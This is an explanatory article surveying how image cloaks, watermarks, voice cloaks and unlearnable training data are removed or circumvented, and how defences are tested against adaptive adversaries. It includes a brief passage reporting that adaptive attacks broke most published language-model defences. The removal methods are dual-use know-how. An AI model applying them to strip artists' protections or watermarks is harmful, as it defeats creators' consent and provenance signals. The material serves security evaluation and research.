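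A better filter greatly increases the number of pictures that protectors must poison. By the earlier estimate, an attack on dogs in the collection of 600 million images would need at least 12,000 poisoned pictures, and the collection has about 600,000 pictures of dogs. If a filter misses 0.02% of poisoned pictures, the protectors would have to plant 60 million for 12,000 to get through. If it misses 6.2%, as LightShed did in the second test, they would need to plant about 194,000. That would still take a huge campaign, but a large art platform has more pictures than that.

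Nightshade's makers anticipated detection and argued that it would also be a success, because a trainer who filters out poisoned pictures is no longer training on them. The perturbation then works as a "do not train" request that the trainer has his own reasons to follow. MediaNama (2024) quotes them as saying that the goal is to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" and not to break models. They also warned that the tool was unlikely to stay future-proof.

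The argument is sound if the trainer discards the pictures he detects, because an artist whose opt-out tags scrapers have ignored would then have her work left out of training, as she wanted. But LightShed has already computed the perturbation by the time it flags a picture, so subtracting it takes almost no extra computation. A trainer who trusts the subtraction can keep the picture, and a forger who wants that artist's style has good reason to. The whole process is also likely to add little to the computation needed for training, since running each picture through an autoencoder once takes far less than training an image generator on it.

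### Asking an image editor to denoise

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, from February 2026, describes a method that needs neither the protection tool nor any training. The researchers gave protected pictures to ordinary image-to-image models, which make a new picture from an existing one and a written instruction, and used instructions as simple as "Denoise the image" or "Smoothen the image". The researchers used four open models and, for some of the harder pictures, OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator, on which they spent about $73 in total.

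Their eight case studies cover six protection schemes. Some are watermarks, hidden signals that let a detector recognise a picture later. PRC adds its watermark while a generator makes the picture, and VINE adds one to a finished picture. The table shows how often four of the schemes still worked after each open model redrew the pictures. UnGANable's figures give the share of faces that a face-manipulation model could not reproduce recognisably. The other figures give the rate at which the detector still found the watermark.

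| Scheme | No removal | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | 100% | 37% | 36% | 22% | 24% |
| PRC | 100% | 88% | 0% | 26% | 26% |
| SIREN | 100% | 15% | 0% | 0.1% | 2% |
| VINE | 100% | 99% | 72% | 82% | 88% |

The method still requires some tuning. The researchers reported the best of eight prompts for each scheme and adjusted how strongly the model reworked the pictures. On UnGANable, the share of faces recovered with Stable Diffusion 3 ranged from 63% to 78% depending on the prompt. A forger can check by eye whether a redrawn face still looks like the right person, but someone removing a watermark needs the detector to know whether it is gone. Without that access, they would have to guess a setting or rework the image more strongly to be safe and accept more damage.

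UnGANable was also easy to defeat. A slight blur, which averages neighbouring pixels, recovered 63% of the faces, about as many as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did.

### Why better generators remove more

The open models remove a perturbation much as noisy upscaling does, by covering it with noise and rebuilding the picture. They compress the picture before adding the noise, which keeps mainly the details people notice. The user sets the amount of noise with a strength value between 0 and 1. More noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture.

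In the PRC tests, redrawing the picture at higher strength removed the watermark more often but also changed the picture more. With FLUX at a strength of 0.05, the detector still found the watermark 98% of the time, compared with 26% at 0.15 and 0.2% at 0.25. At 0.15, the average squared difference between the redrawn picture and the watermarked one was roughly 2.7 times its initial value, and at 0.25 it was roughly 4.4 times.

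A better generator makes fewer mistakes when it fills in what the noise has hidden, so the adversary can add more noise before the picture's quality drops. It may also make better use of the prompt. FLUX left 42% of the PRC watermarks detectable without a prompt and 26% with one.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, the smallest of the four models in the table, did worst or very nearly worst throughout, but the larger models did not rank strictly by size. Stable Diffusion 3 recovered more UnGANable faces than SDXL did, with less than a third as many weights. SDXL removed the most in three of the four rows, but it also changed the pictures more. Its squared error on PRC pictures was about 2.5 times that of FLUX, which is why the researchers preferred FLUX.

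GPT-4o had mixed results on the pictures that the open models had failed to clean. It cut the share of detectable PRC watermarks from 26% to 6%, but raised the share of recovered UnGANable faces only from 77.8% to 78.6%. It redraws pictures more freely than the other models, and its faces scored higher on quality than the originals, but that may not help if they no longer look like the same person.

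One experiment compares the two approaches directly. The researchers fine-tuned SDXL on pairs of clean and UnGANable-protected faces, much as LightShed is trained, and the share of faces it recovered rose from 64% to 70%. Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model, recovered 78% without any such training, so an adversary would have gained more by waiting for it than by fine-tuning SDXL against the protection.

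Zhao and colleagues offer a further explanation, based on what happens when a perturbation fails to transfer. When an adversarial example doesn't fool a second classifier, the attack fails but the perturbation stays in the picture. A second image generator that the cloak doesn't fool, however, redraws the picture without it. The adversary can then edit the clean copy as often as he likes, using the same model that the protector optimised against.

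Two cleaning tools test this. VAE-Trans retrains the encoder of a latent diffusion model and leaves the decoder unchanged, so the cleaning model stays in the same family as the protector's surrogate. EditorClean adds a little noise to the picture, then reconstructs it from an instruction using a diffusion transformer, whose architecture differs from the surrogate's.

The EditorClean evaluation covered 2,100 editing tasks on portraits, objects and animals, using pictures protected by PhotoGuard, Mist and four other methods. It compared each edit with the same edit of the unprotected picture. Cleaning with EditorClean improved the match by 3 to 6 decibels, cutting the average squared difference by between half and three quarters. EditorClean typically did about 2 decibels better than earlier cleaning methods, which corresponds to a squared difference about 37% lower. Edits of the cleaned pictures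 still did not fully match edits of the unprotected ones.

### Specialised removers on Mist

The eight case studies also compare general-purpose editors with removers built for a specific task. INSIGHT, published in 2024, removes style cloaks using a photo that the adversary takes of the protected picture. The photo records what a person sees, so an invisible cloak should hardly appear in it. INSIGHT then adjusts the protected file until a generator's encoder and denoiser respond to it as they do to the photo.

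The researchers cleaned 19 Mist-protected paintings by Van Gogh separately with INSIGHT and FLUX, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each set using DreamBooth. A classifier then sorted the generated images into 40 art styles. The correct style was among its top three predictions for 1.3% of the images when the model was trained on the uncleaned paintings, 48.2% after cleaning with INSIGHT and 74.6% after cleaning with FLUX.

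FLUX clearly did better, but it's hard to say how much of the style it recovered. Even after FLUX, the classifier ranked the correct style first for only 4.1% of images, and the comparison includes no model trained on unprotected paintings. Image generators can also already imitate Van Gogh well, so the Glaze team's objection to the IMPRESS tests applies here too.

A user study compared several removers on pictures of cats. The researchers protected 100 pictures with Mist, cleaned them and ran textual inversion on groups of five. Fifteen participants then compared the resulting images with images from unprotected pictures, with three people judging each pair. LightShed did badly, as participants preferred the images from unprotected pictures in about 85% of pairs or more when asked about noise, detail or how well the image fitted the word "cat". Noisy upscaling also did poorly on noise, detail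 and realism. With GPT-4o the preference was reversed, and participants found the images from unprotected pictures more realistic in only 18% of pairs.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* concludes that LightShed failed to remove Mist. This finding is unlikely to reflect hostility to LightShed, since Murtuza Jadliwala worked on both projects. But Mist had little effect on these images to begin with. Participants always found images made from uncleaned protected pictures noisier than those made from unprotected pictures, yet they found the latter more realistic in only 44% of pairs. Images made from pictures cleaned with LightShed fared much worse in this comparison, so LightShed probably damaged the pictures. The researchers had changed its output from 512 to 256 pixels a side, which may have made it work less well.

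GPT-4o's success may not extend to unfamiliar artistic styles. A generator trained on many pictures of cats can turn a spoiled picture of a cat into a better one than the original. But if its training data included little of an illustrator's style, it may replace her unusual lines with ordinary ones. The test also used only 20 pairs of images for each method.

### The watermark that a specialised method removed best

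UnMarker, a method for removing watermarks, beat the general-purpose editors in one case, against the Tree-Ring watermark. UnMarker directly disturbs the frequencies in a picture. High frequencies are fine grain and sharp edges, and low frequencies are gradual changes such as shading. Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the random noise from which a generator starts, so the watermark affects the whole composition. The table shows how often the detector still found the watermark in 91 pictures.

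| Method | Without cropping | After cropping 10% |
|---|---|---|
| UnMarker, high and low frequencies | 90% | 18% |
| UnMarker, low frequencies only | 96% | 29% |
| FLUX | 79% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 56% |

UnMarker did worse than both editors until the researchers also cropped the pictures. Cropping helped the editors much less. The researchers suspect that Tree-Ring concentrates its signal near the edges, but did not establish this.

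The best result came with a large loss of quality. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is worse, the cropped pictures scored 68 after the stronger version of UnMarker, 16 after the gentler one and 8 after GPT-4o. GPT-4o's pictures look good but differ in detail from its inputs, which matters to someone who wants the same picture without its watermark. The experiment began with 100 pictures, but GPT-4o's safety filter wrongly refused nine.

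### Voice cloaks

Researchers have built similar protections for speech. A speaker adds a faint perturbation to a recording before posting it, so that software that clones voices from short samples produces a voice unlike hers. *De-AntiFake* (2025) tested these protections against adversaries who clean the recording first. Existing cleaning methods removed much of the perturbation, but they also distorted the features that cloning models rely on, so the clones were still worse than clones from clean speech. The paper's method therefore adds a second stage, which uses the phonemes, the units of sound that make up the words, to bring the cleaned recording closer to natural speech. This stage serves much the same purpose as the upscaler in noisy upscaling. The full method defeated the protections more effectively than earlier cleaning methods did.

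### Designing perturbations that survive removal

A protector who knows how adversaries will clean her pictures can try to take that into account. For UnGANable, this would mean solving

maximise over δ: difference between F(D(x + δ)) and F(x)

where F extracts the features of a face and D is the denoiser that the adversary will use. A perturbation that scores well still misleads F after the denoiser has done its work.

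The paper with the eight case studies tested this on the 17 faces mentioned earlier, using SDXL as the denoiser. Three of the 17 kept their protection when SDXL cleaned them again. The new cloaks also changed the pictures about three times as much, measured by squared error. The score that the software maximises stopped improving after four steps, whereas it had climbed steadily without the denoiser.

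A protector could probably do better than this. The experiment denoised the picture after each optimisation step and continued from the result, so each round of denoising could erase what the previous step had added. A stronger version would calculate how each colour value affects the denoiser's output and look for changes that survive denoising. This takes more computation, and the results might still hold only for that denoiser. StyleGuard already includes an upscaler in its optimisation, but noisy upscaling was still effective in tests by Kang and colleagues.

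The failure with SIREN is even harder to interpret. When the researchers put FLUX into SIREN's training, the part of the loss that makes the mark detectable never improved properly. They also used a detector trained on ordinary marks to look for the new ones. The drop in detection from 99% to zero may therefore mean the training never produced a mark this detector could read, in which case there was nothing to remove.

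Another idea is to build the perturbation from lower frequencies. If the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent, averaging each block of nine pixels cuts its typical size to a third, so a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to less than 3/255. A pattern that changes slowly across the picture is nearly the same in all nine pixels, so averaging barely affects it. Redrawing models also tend to preserve gradual changes, because these carry much of what a picture shows.

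VINE puts its watermark in the low frequencies for this reason, and it resisted the editors better than any other scheme in the first table. But the researchers noticed faint marks along the edges of the pictures. When they cropped 0.7% off each picture and enlarged the rest to the original size, detection fell from 100% to 6.6%. They still consider low frequencies promising and attribute the failure to how VINE uses them. An adversary who tried only image editors would have thought VINE fairly robust.

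BlurGuard, a 2025 method for blocking edits, applies the same idea to protective perturbations. It blurs the perturbation by a different amount in each region of the picture, so that its mix of frequencies is harder to recognise as noise. This is meant to make the perturbation hard to remove as well as hard to see. The BlurGuard paper judged each protected picture by the removal method that harmed its protection most, which corresponds to the minimum over methods in the earlier inequality. By this measure, BlurGuard consistently improved on existing protections, and its perturbations were also less visible. However, the minimum covers only the methods tested, and an untested one could still succeed, just as cropping the edges worked against VINE, which had held up well until then.

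## Unlearnable training data against changed training methods

A forger needs pictures that still look right after cleaning, but someone training a classifier can distort the training pictures however he likes, as long as the finished model recognises unperturbed ones. He can also leave the pictures alone and change the training method. Unlearnable examples work through a shortcut, a faint pattern that predicts the label so well that the network learns little else. The adversary therefore has to make the pattern useless as a predictor or stop the network from relying on it.

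### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the pattern useless. Before each weight update, the software alters every training picture, within a set limit, in whatever way most raises the network's error. In the earlier example of birds and ships, the protector's pattern shifts a weighted sum of 100 pixels by 3.1 standard deviations. If the software may also change each pixel by 8/255, it can cancel this shift completely, so the sum no longer separates birds from ships. The network then has to use features that changes this small cannot erase, such as the outline of a wing.

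Adversarial training reached 85% accuracy on the unlearnable version of CIFAR-10 that Huang and colleagues made, compared with about 95% for ordinary training on clean data. When they tripled their perturbation budget to 24/255, accuracy fell only to 79%.

Robust error-minimising noise, introduced in 2022, includes adversarial training in the optimisation:

minimise over θ: average of [ minimise over δ: ( maximise over ε: L(f(x + δ + ε), y) ) ]

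Here ε is the change that adversarial training makes to the protected picture. The noise δ has to keep the classifier's error low even after the worst such change. This helped considerably in the tests in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), where adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 reached 89% accuracy on Huang's noise but only 48% on the robust version.

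The protector still has to guess the adversary's training budget, which the adversary chooses after getting the files and can vary over several attempts. According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), robust noise of this kind works only if the adversary trains with less than half of the protector's budget. The birds and ships example suggests why such a small budget might not be enough for the adversary. Half the budget can only halve the shift, and the remaining 1.55 standard deviations still give the right category about 94% of the time. Another scheme, ENTF, works against large training budgets but not against small ones or ordinary training.

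Trying several takes time, though. Adversarial training took Dang, Hu and colleagues 5.3 hours on average, compared with 0.7 for ordinary training.

### Compression and augmentation

Image Shortcut Squeezing, from 2023, takes much less computation. The adversary turns the pictures grey, saves them as JPEGs or reduces the number of colour levels. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of the noise. Greyscale merges the colour channels, so a pattern that brightens red and darkens green partly cancels out. The method matches the compression to the type of perturbation, according to *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026).

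Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, measured the effect of JPEG compression on a pretrained network. At quality 10, which visibly damages the pictures, the network reached 74% accuracy with or without Huang's noise. At quality 40, it reached 79% both on clean pictures and on pictures with robust error-minimising noise. Compression had therefore removed the protection, though accuracy was 5 to 10 percentage points lower than on clean, uncompressed pictures.

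Compression works better against some kinds of noise than others. *ARMOR* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a modified form of JPEG on networks trained from scratch. The compression raised accuracy from 21% to 68% on a version of Fowl's noise, but only from 25% to 31% on Huang's.

Augmentation means altering training pictures, for example by cropping, rotating or recolouring them, so that a model depends less on incidental details. Ordinary augmentation only partly defeats unlearnable examples. Among the four methods Huang and colleagues tried, the highest accuracy was 59% when each picture had its own noise and 23% when all pictures in a category shared the same noise.

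UEraser, another countermeasure from 2023, makes several altered versions of each picture and trains the model on the one with the highest error. The shortcut keeps the error low, so if a version has a high error, the alteration has probably broken the shortcut. In tests by Dang, Hu and colleagues, UEraser reached 86% accuracy on Huang's noise.

ARMOR is a method for making protective noise that withstands data augmentation. It applies augmentation while computing the noise, choosing for each class the augmentation whose effect on training is closest to that of unaugmented images. Its surrogate model also has an extra module that relates distant parts of an image to each other. When a standard network was trained on images protected with Huang's noise, DeepAA, an automatic augmentation method, raised its accuracy from 25% to 56%. With ARMOR's noise, the same network reached only 29% with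 DeepAA, and four other networks reached 28–31%.

These results are less impressive than they look, because ARMOR's way of choosing alterations is modelled on DeepAA. Gong and colleagues also tested four other augmentation methods, but unlike UEraser, none of the five deliberately picks the most damaging version of a picture. Their numbers are also hard to compare with those in other papers. For example, blending pairs of pictures gave 34% on Huang's noise in their tests and 59% in Huang's.

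Dang, Sura and Xiong automated the search for damaging alterations. The adversary first trains a surrogate on the protected pictures until it relies on the shortcut. He then freezes its weights and searches up to 18 operations for the combinations that most increase its error while keeping the pictures recognisable. Finally, he trains his real model on pictures altered this way. He needs only the published files, so keeping the protection tool secret would not stop him.

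The search reached 80% accuracy on Huang's noise, compared with 77% for random combinations of the same operations. UEraser reached 84% in the same test without a search. The combinations found for Huang's noise also transferred badly. On autoregressive noise, which follows a fixed mathematical rule, they reached only 22%, while UEraser reached 89%. On a third kind of noise, NTGA, accuracy rose from 55% to 86% when the adversary repeated the search on the data he wanted to use.

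Dang, Sura and Xiong explain the poor transfer with a 2023 analysis by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. A weighted sum of pixels can separate the categories in Huang's noise but not in autoregressive noise, so the example of birds and ships does not describe every scheme. Dang, Sura and Xiong also considered a protector who makes her noise resistant to some of the operations. They argue that the search would concentrate on the remaining operations, but did not test this.

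### Cleaning the pictures first

An adversary can also clean the pictures with a diffusion model, much as in noisy upscaling. Mistakes in the rebuilt pictures matter less to him than to a forger, because he only needs the object in each picture, such as a ship, to stay recognizable.

Dang, Hu and colleagues, who developed staged training, measured how well a standard network classified clean CIFAR-10 pictures after training on protected ones. The table shows their results. The one-pixel shortcut changes a single pixel in each picture by a large amount.

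| Training method | Huang's noise | Robust error-minimising noise | Fowl's noise | One-pixel shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20% | 22% | 7% | 22% |
| Adversarial training | 89% | 48% | 74% | 21% |
| UEraser | 86% | 67% | 51% | 70% |
| Diffusion cleaning | 82% | 81% | 73% | 76% |
| Staged training | 87% | 79% | 85% | 76% |

Adversarial training fails against the one-pixel shortcut because it prepares the network for small changes, and the shortcut makes a large change to one pixel. Diffusion cleaning is the most consistent method, with 68% to 83% accuracy on the seven schemes tested. An adversary who used the best of these methods for each scheme would get at least 73% accuracy, compared with 92% for ordinary training on clean data.

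He would need some clean, labelled pictures to find out which method had worked. A network that has learned the shortcut does very well on the protected pictures, so he can't tell from its training accuracy whether the method worked. A few hundred clean pictures would be enough for this check, far fewer than he would need to train a good classifier.

### What the network learns first

Networks learn something real from unlearnable data before they come to rely on the shortcut. When Dang, Hu and colleagues trained a network on Huang's noise, its accuracy on clean test pictures rose during the first few passes through the data. After the third pass, training accuracy jumped and test accuracy collapsed. Huang and colleagues had seen something similar when they added protected pictures of ships to a larger dataset. The network recognised 60% of clean ships early in training but had lost this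 ability by the end.

A protector who checks only the final accuracy would conclude that the network had learned nothing from her pictures. An adversary with a few clean test pictures could stop training when accuracy on them peaks, or find a way to keep what the network has learned.

Dang, Hu and colleagues looked for the part of the network that learns the shortcut. They trained one network on clean data, copied the first half of its main blocks into a new network, froze them, and trained the rest on protected pictures. In a second version, they copied and froze the last half instead. The first version did better on clean test pictures, which suggests that the early layers pick up the noise and mislead the later ones.

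Their staged training is designed to prevent this. The software monitors how tightly the network's internal responses cluster by category. Unusually tight clusters suggest that the network is learning the shortcut, so when they appear, the software restores the last saved version of the network and slows learning, starting with the early layers. The full method also changes the colours of the training pictures and ends with fine-tuning.

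These additions account for much of its success. On Huang's noise, staged training alone reached 59%, adding colour changes raised this to 80%, and fine-tuning raised it to 87%. The full method also reached 94% on clean data, so an adversary could use it without knowing whether his pictures carried any noise. Dang, Hu and colleagues also tested a protector who included staged training when computing her noise, but the resulting protection was weak.

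### Starting from a pretrained model

Most tests of unlearnable examples train a network from scratch. In practice, people often fine-tune a network that somebody else trained on a large public dataset. They may do this to save labelling work, without having heard of unlearnable examples.

Li and colleagues tested six older schemes on networks already trained on ImageNet. The table compares a ResNet-18, a common small network, trained from scratch on protected CIFAR-10 with a pretrained one. BAIT is their own scheme.

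| Protection | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Huang's noise | 16% | 62% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15% | 74% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 11% | 83% |
| Linearly separable noise | 14% | 54% |
| Game unlearnable examples | 13% | 23% |
| 14A, a universal noise generator | 41% | 66% |
| BAIT | 10% | 14% |

The pretrained network reached 84% accuracy with clean pictures and 62–83% with four of the older schemes, so one of them had almost no effect. Game unlearnable examples worked well against this network, but a larger pretrained network, ResNet-50, reached 71% despite them. Huang and colleagues got 95% on clean data by training from scratch, so the table does not show the best accuracy an adversary could achieve.

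To test whether prior knowledge was responsible, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the network's pretrained layers with randomly initialized ones. Accuracy on clean pictures fell steadily until the network behaved like one trained from scratch. A pretrained network can already partly tell birds from ships, so it can reduce its training error by improving on real features and depends less on the noise. Its weights also changed about as much on Huang's noise as on clean data, whereas those of a network trained from scratch changed far less.

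Another test fits the finding about early layers. When Li and colleagues froze either of the first two pretrained layers, accuracy rose for several schemes, most sharply for game unlearnable examples. Freezing a later layer lowered accuracy. An adversary can freeze early layers without extra resources.

### BAIT and an adversary who knows it

BAIT tries to make the noise stronger evidence than the picture itself. Each category has its own noise, and the protector solves

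minimise over δ: average of L(f(x_i + δ_j; θ), j), where θ minimises the average of L(f(x_i + δ_i; θ), i)

Here x_i is a picture from category i, and δ_j is the noise for a different category j. The first part adjusts the noise so that a pretrained surrogate classifies a bird with the ship noise as a ship. The second part trains the surrogate on pictures with their own category's noise and correct labels, as the adversary will do. In the published dataset, each picture carries its own category's noise, and a model trained on this dataset learns the noise instead of the animals and vehicles.

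The software starts with wrong categories that the surrogate easily confuses with the right one, then moves on to random ones and finishes with the least similar. This order matters, as using only the first stage left accuracy at 24% instead of 14%. Giving older schemes a pretrained surrogate was not enough. Accuracy fell from 62% to 60% for Huang's noise and from 74% to 56% for robust error-minimising noise.

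BAIT also outperformed the older schemes on other networks and datasets, though its protection was weaker there. On 100 ImageNet categories, a model trained on the protected data still reached 24% accuracy, compared with 1% for random guessing.

Li and colleagues did not test BAIT against an adversary who knows how it works. They tried three standard augmentation methods, which raised accuracy to 21% at most. They also tried JPEG compression, with which the network reached 27% at quality 20 and 68% at quality 10, close to the 74% it achieved on clean pictures compressed the same way. They discount the result at quality 10 because such strong compression visibly damages the pictures, but that damage would not deter someone who only wants a working classifier.

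An informed adversary could also exploit the noise being the same in every picture in a category. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per category. Averaging them shrinks the random differences between pictures about 70-fold but leaves the shared noise at full strength, on top of a blurry average bird or ship. The adversary could try to estimate the noise from this average and subtract it from each picture. This might fail if the noise is itself smooth, but it requires very little computation and no access to the tool.

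Orthogonal projection, a published countermeasure, exploits a similar weakness by removing the patterns that a simple linear classifier relies on. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) includes it in a survey of countermeasures, but Li and colleagues did not try it on BAIT. They also did not report results for adversarial training, UEraser or diffusion cleaning.

### Clean pictures in the mix

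BAIT no longer protects a dataset as a whole if a small part of it is clean. The pretrained network reached 72% when 90% of the training pictures carried BAIT's noise, compared with 14% when all of them did. Training on the clean 10% alone gave 68%, so the protected pictures still added little. With Huang's noise on the same 90%, the network reached 77%.

This is a serious problem for someone trying to make a whole collection useless, but less so for someone protecting only her own pictures. Huang and colleagues protected all the training photos of 50 people in a face dataset that also included more than 10,000 other people. A network trained on this dataset recognised the 50 in only 16% of their clean photos, compared with 86% for everyone else.

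However, the same network could still tell fairly well whether two clean photos showed the same protected person, because it had learned how to compare faces from the thousands of unprotected people. A company that searches a gallery for the closest match needs this ability, so unlearnable photos would do little to protect a person if the company also had a clean photo of them.

Updating the noise can also weaken it. Huang and colleagues simulated an update by giving each picture one of two noise patterns for its category. Accuracy rose only from 16% to 25% with ordinary training, but from 23% to 56% with automatic augmentation.

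*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents noise meant to lower a network's accuracy even when the training set also contains clean pictures. When half of CIFAR-10 carried this noise, a network trained on the whole set reached 70% accuracy, compared with 91% for one trained only on the clean half. With Huang's noise on half the pictures instead, the network trained on the whole set reached 93%. An adversary who can recognise the new noise would therefore do better to discard the protected pictures. Keeping those pictures out of training may be all that their owner wants.

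### What the guarantees cover

Every result so far comes from testing particular training methods, and an untested method might do better. Researchers have tried to prove more general results in two lines of work.

*Provably Unlearnable Examples* (2025) certifies an upper limit on the test accuracy a model can achieve, according to *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026). It uses parametric smoothing, which examines how a model behaves under small random changes to its weights. The limit applies to models whose weights are close to those of the model used in the proof. It does not cover an adversary who uses a different architecture or whose training leads to very different weights, for example by starting from a pretrained model.

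Zhang and colleagues instead try to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data. If a blurry picture is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, even the best possible classifier will be wrong half the time. They describe the data as harder to learn from "regardless of the training algorithm", which sounds like a guarantee against every training method.

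They prove something much narrower. The Bayes error of real pictures is unknown, so they estimate it by checking how often pictures with similar features have different labels. Their theorem is that, with small enough steps, the optimisation will not lower this estimate. Leaving the dataset unchanged would not lower it either. The theorem sets no limit on how well a model trained on the protected pictures can classify clean ones, so it does not rule out success by any adversary.

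The estimate also depends on the network that computes the features, here a ResNet-18. People can still recognise what the protected pictures show, so the pictures still contain the information needed to classify them. On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 6% to 25%, which would still allow 75% accuracy on the protected pictures. Ordinary training reached only 28% on clean test pictures, so most of the measured protection must come from something other than the quantity in the theorem. Adversarial training raised accuracy to 74.5%.

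## How to test a defence against an adversary who adapts to it

Most designers of cloaks and unlearnable data use static evaluation, testing against a fixed set of countermeasures that nobody built for their particular tool. People who defend image classifiers did the same for years, until a small group of researchers kept breaking their defences and wrote down how. In that research, the adversary perturbs the picture and moves second. The method still carries over to cloaks, where the defender perturbs the picture, because it depends on the adversary moving second.

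### Ten detectors

By 2017, attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, so several teams tried to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten of these detectors against three adversaries. The first didn't know that a detector existed, the second knew the detector's training method but had to train a copy, and the third had the detector itself, including its weights. All ten detectors failed against the third adversary, and six did much worse than their designers had believed even against the first.

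One detector ran each picture through a network 30 times, randomly switching off some of the network's units each time. An ordinary picture should get the same label nearly every time, while an adversarial picture's label should vary. The detector caught 95% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures that Carlini and Wagner made without considering the detector. They then tailored an attack to it by combining the classifier's score and the detector's into a single loss, a method that had worked against earlier detectors, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting pictures.

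The attack had failed because the merged loss varied too widely in scale for the search to work properly. A tester who stopped there would have reported a fairly good defence. Carlini and Wagner instead dropped the merged loss and looked for pictures that many fixed copies of the network, each with different units switched off, would all misread in the same way. This worked 98% of the time. They still rated this detector the best of the ten because it forced the adversary to make changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, though people still could not see them.

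They also asked designers to report false alarms. Two of the detectors could catch 70% of adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures only by also rejecting 40% of ordinary ones. For a cloak, the nearest equivalent to a false alarm is the damage it does to the artist's own picture. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most tests of defences for AI agents still use a fixed attack and do not report false alarms.

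### Hidden gradients

An adversary usually finds a perturbation by following the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a tiny change to each colour value would affect the classifier's error. A defence can make this list useless without making the classifier any harder to fool, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose that brightening part of a bird picture gradually raises the classifier's score for "ship" from 0.40 to 0.60, and that the defence rounds every score to the nearest 0.01. A tiny change in brightness now usually leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the adversary which changes would help. Brightening that part enough still makes the classifier label the bird a ship.

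Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. When a processing step had no useful gradient, they ran the real step but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. When a defence used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

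Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, rewrites each colour value as a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A classifier that combined it with adversarial training got 80% of perturbed pictures right when the designers attacked it directly. But they also found that perturbations computed on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%. An adversary with full access could have used those perturbations too, so the direct attack should have done at least as well. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30% by using a smooth approximation of the encoding in their attack. Adversarial training alone reaches about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier less robust.

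### Adaptive tests that still went wrong

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then broke thirteen recent defences without needing new techniques, although almost all thirteen had been tested this way. Designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out which attack would best test their own.

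A detector from a paper called *The Odds are Odd* is a good example, because its designers used the right technique and still got the wrong answer. The detector assumes that adversarial examples are fragile. It adds random noise to a picture many times and checks how far the winning label's lead over each other label shrinks:

suspicion = lead without noise − average lead with noise

If the lead shrinks too much, the detector rejects the picture. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the analysis by Tramèr and colleagues.

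| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Attack that makes the smallest possible change | 0.5 | −6 | 6.5 |
| Attack that maximises the classifier's error | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| The same attack, averaged over noise | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Attack that imitates an ordinary picture's scores | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The designers knew that their detector was random, so they tried the standard remedy of averaging the attack over noise. This made the adversarial pictures less fragile, but the attack still aimed for the largest possible error. That gave the wrong label an abnormally large lead, which had plenty of room to shrink. The designers reported that the detector caught 71.4% of adversarial pictures.

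The adversary needs a lead that looks normal, not a large one. Tramèr and colleagues perturbed the target picture until the classifier's scores for it matched those for an ordinary picture from another category. The detector caught 17% of the results, or 10% in a slower version that used ten kinds of noise. When they averaged this new objective over noise, the detector caught none, though it rejected some ordinary pictures by mistake. Fawkes imitates a real person's features partly for the same reason.

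Another of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, hides the gradient on purpose. Each layer of the network keeps only its strongest responses and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can change which ones it keeps. Its designers tested it with gradient searches of 20 to 40 steps and with perturbations computed on a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest attack available without a gradient. Such perturbations typically work less than half the time, so they were unlikely to show that the true accuracy was below the reported 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the error around a few pictures and found that it jumped between plateaus. To smooth out the jumps, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of each picture. After 100 steps of this attack, the network's accuracy was 0.16%.

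The same pattern has since recurred in language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive tests of twelve defences. Developers had claimed near-zero attack success for most of them, but the adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Testing may get even harder, because the problems researchers now study are less clearly defined than small changes to pictures, on which progress was already slow, as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues.

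### Applying the method to cloaks

A test should start from a claim precise enough to be proved wrong. For Glaze, one might be: "A forger with 18 pictures cloaked at the highest setting, no clean ones, and any image generator released by June 2026 will win at most 20% of votes against imitations of unprotected art." This limits how far the cloak may change a picture, what the forger holds and which models he may use, but not how long he may compute. Athalye and colleagues consider limits on computing time meaningless, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust. By this standard, it is a weak argument for unlearnable examples that the adversarial training used to defeat them takes a lot of computation.

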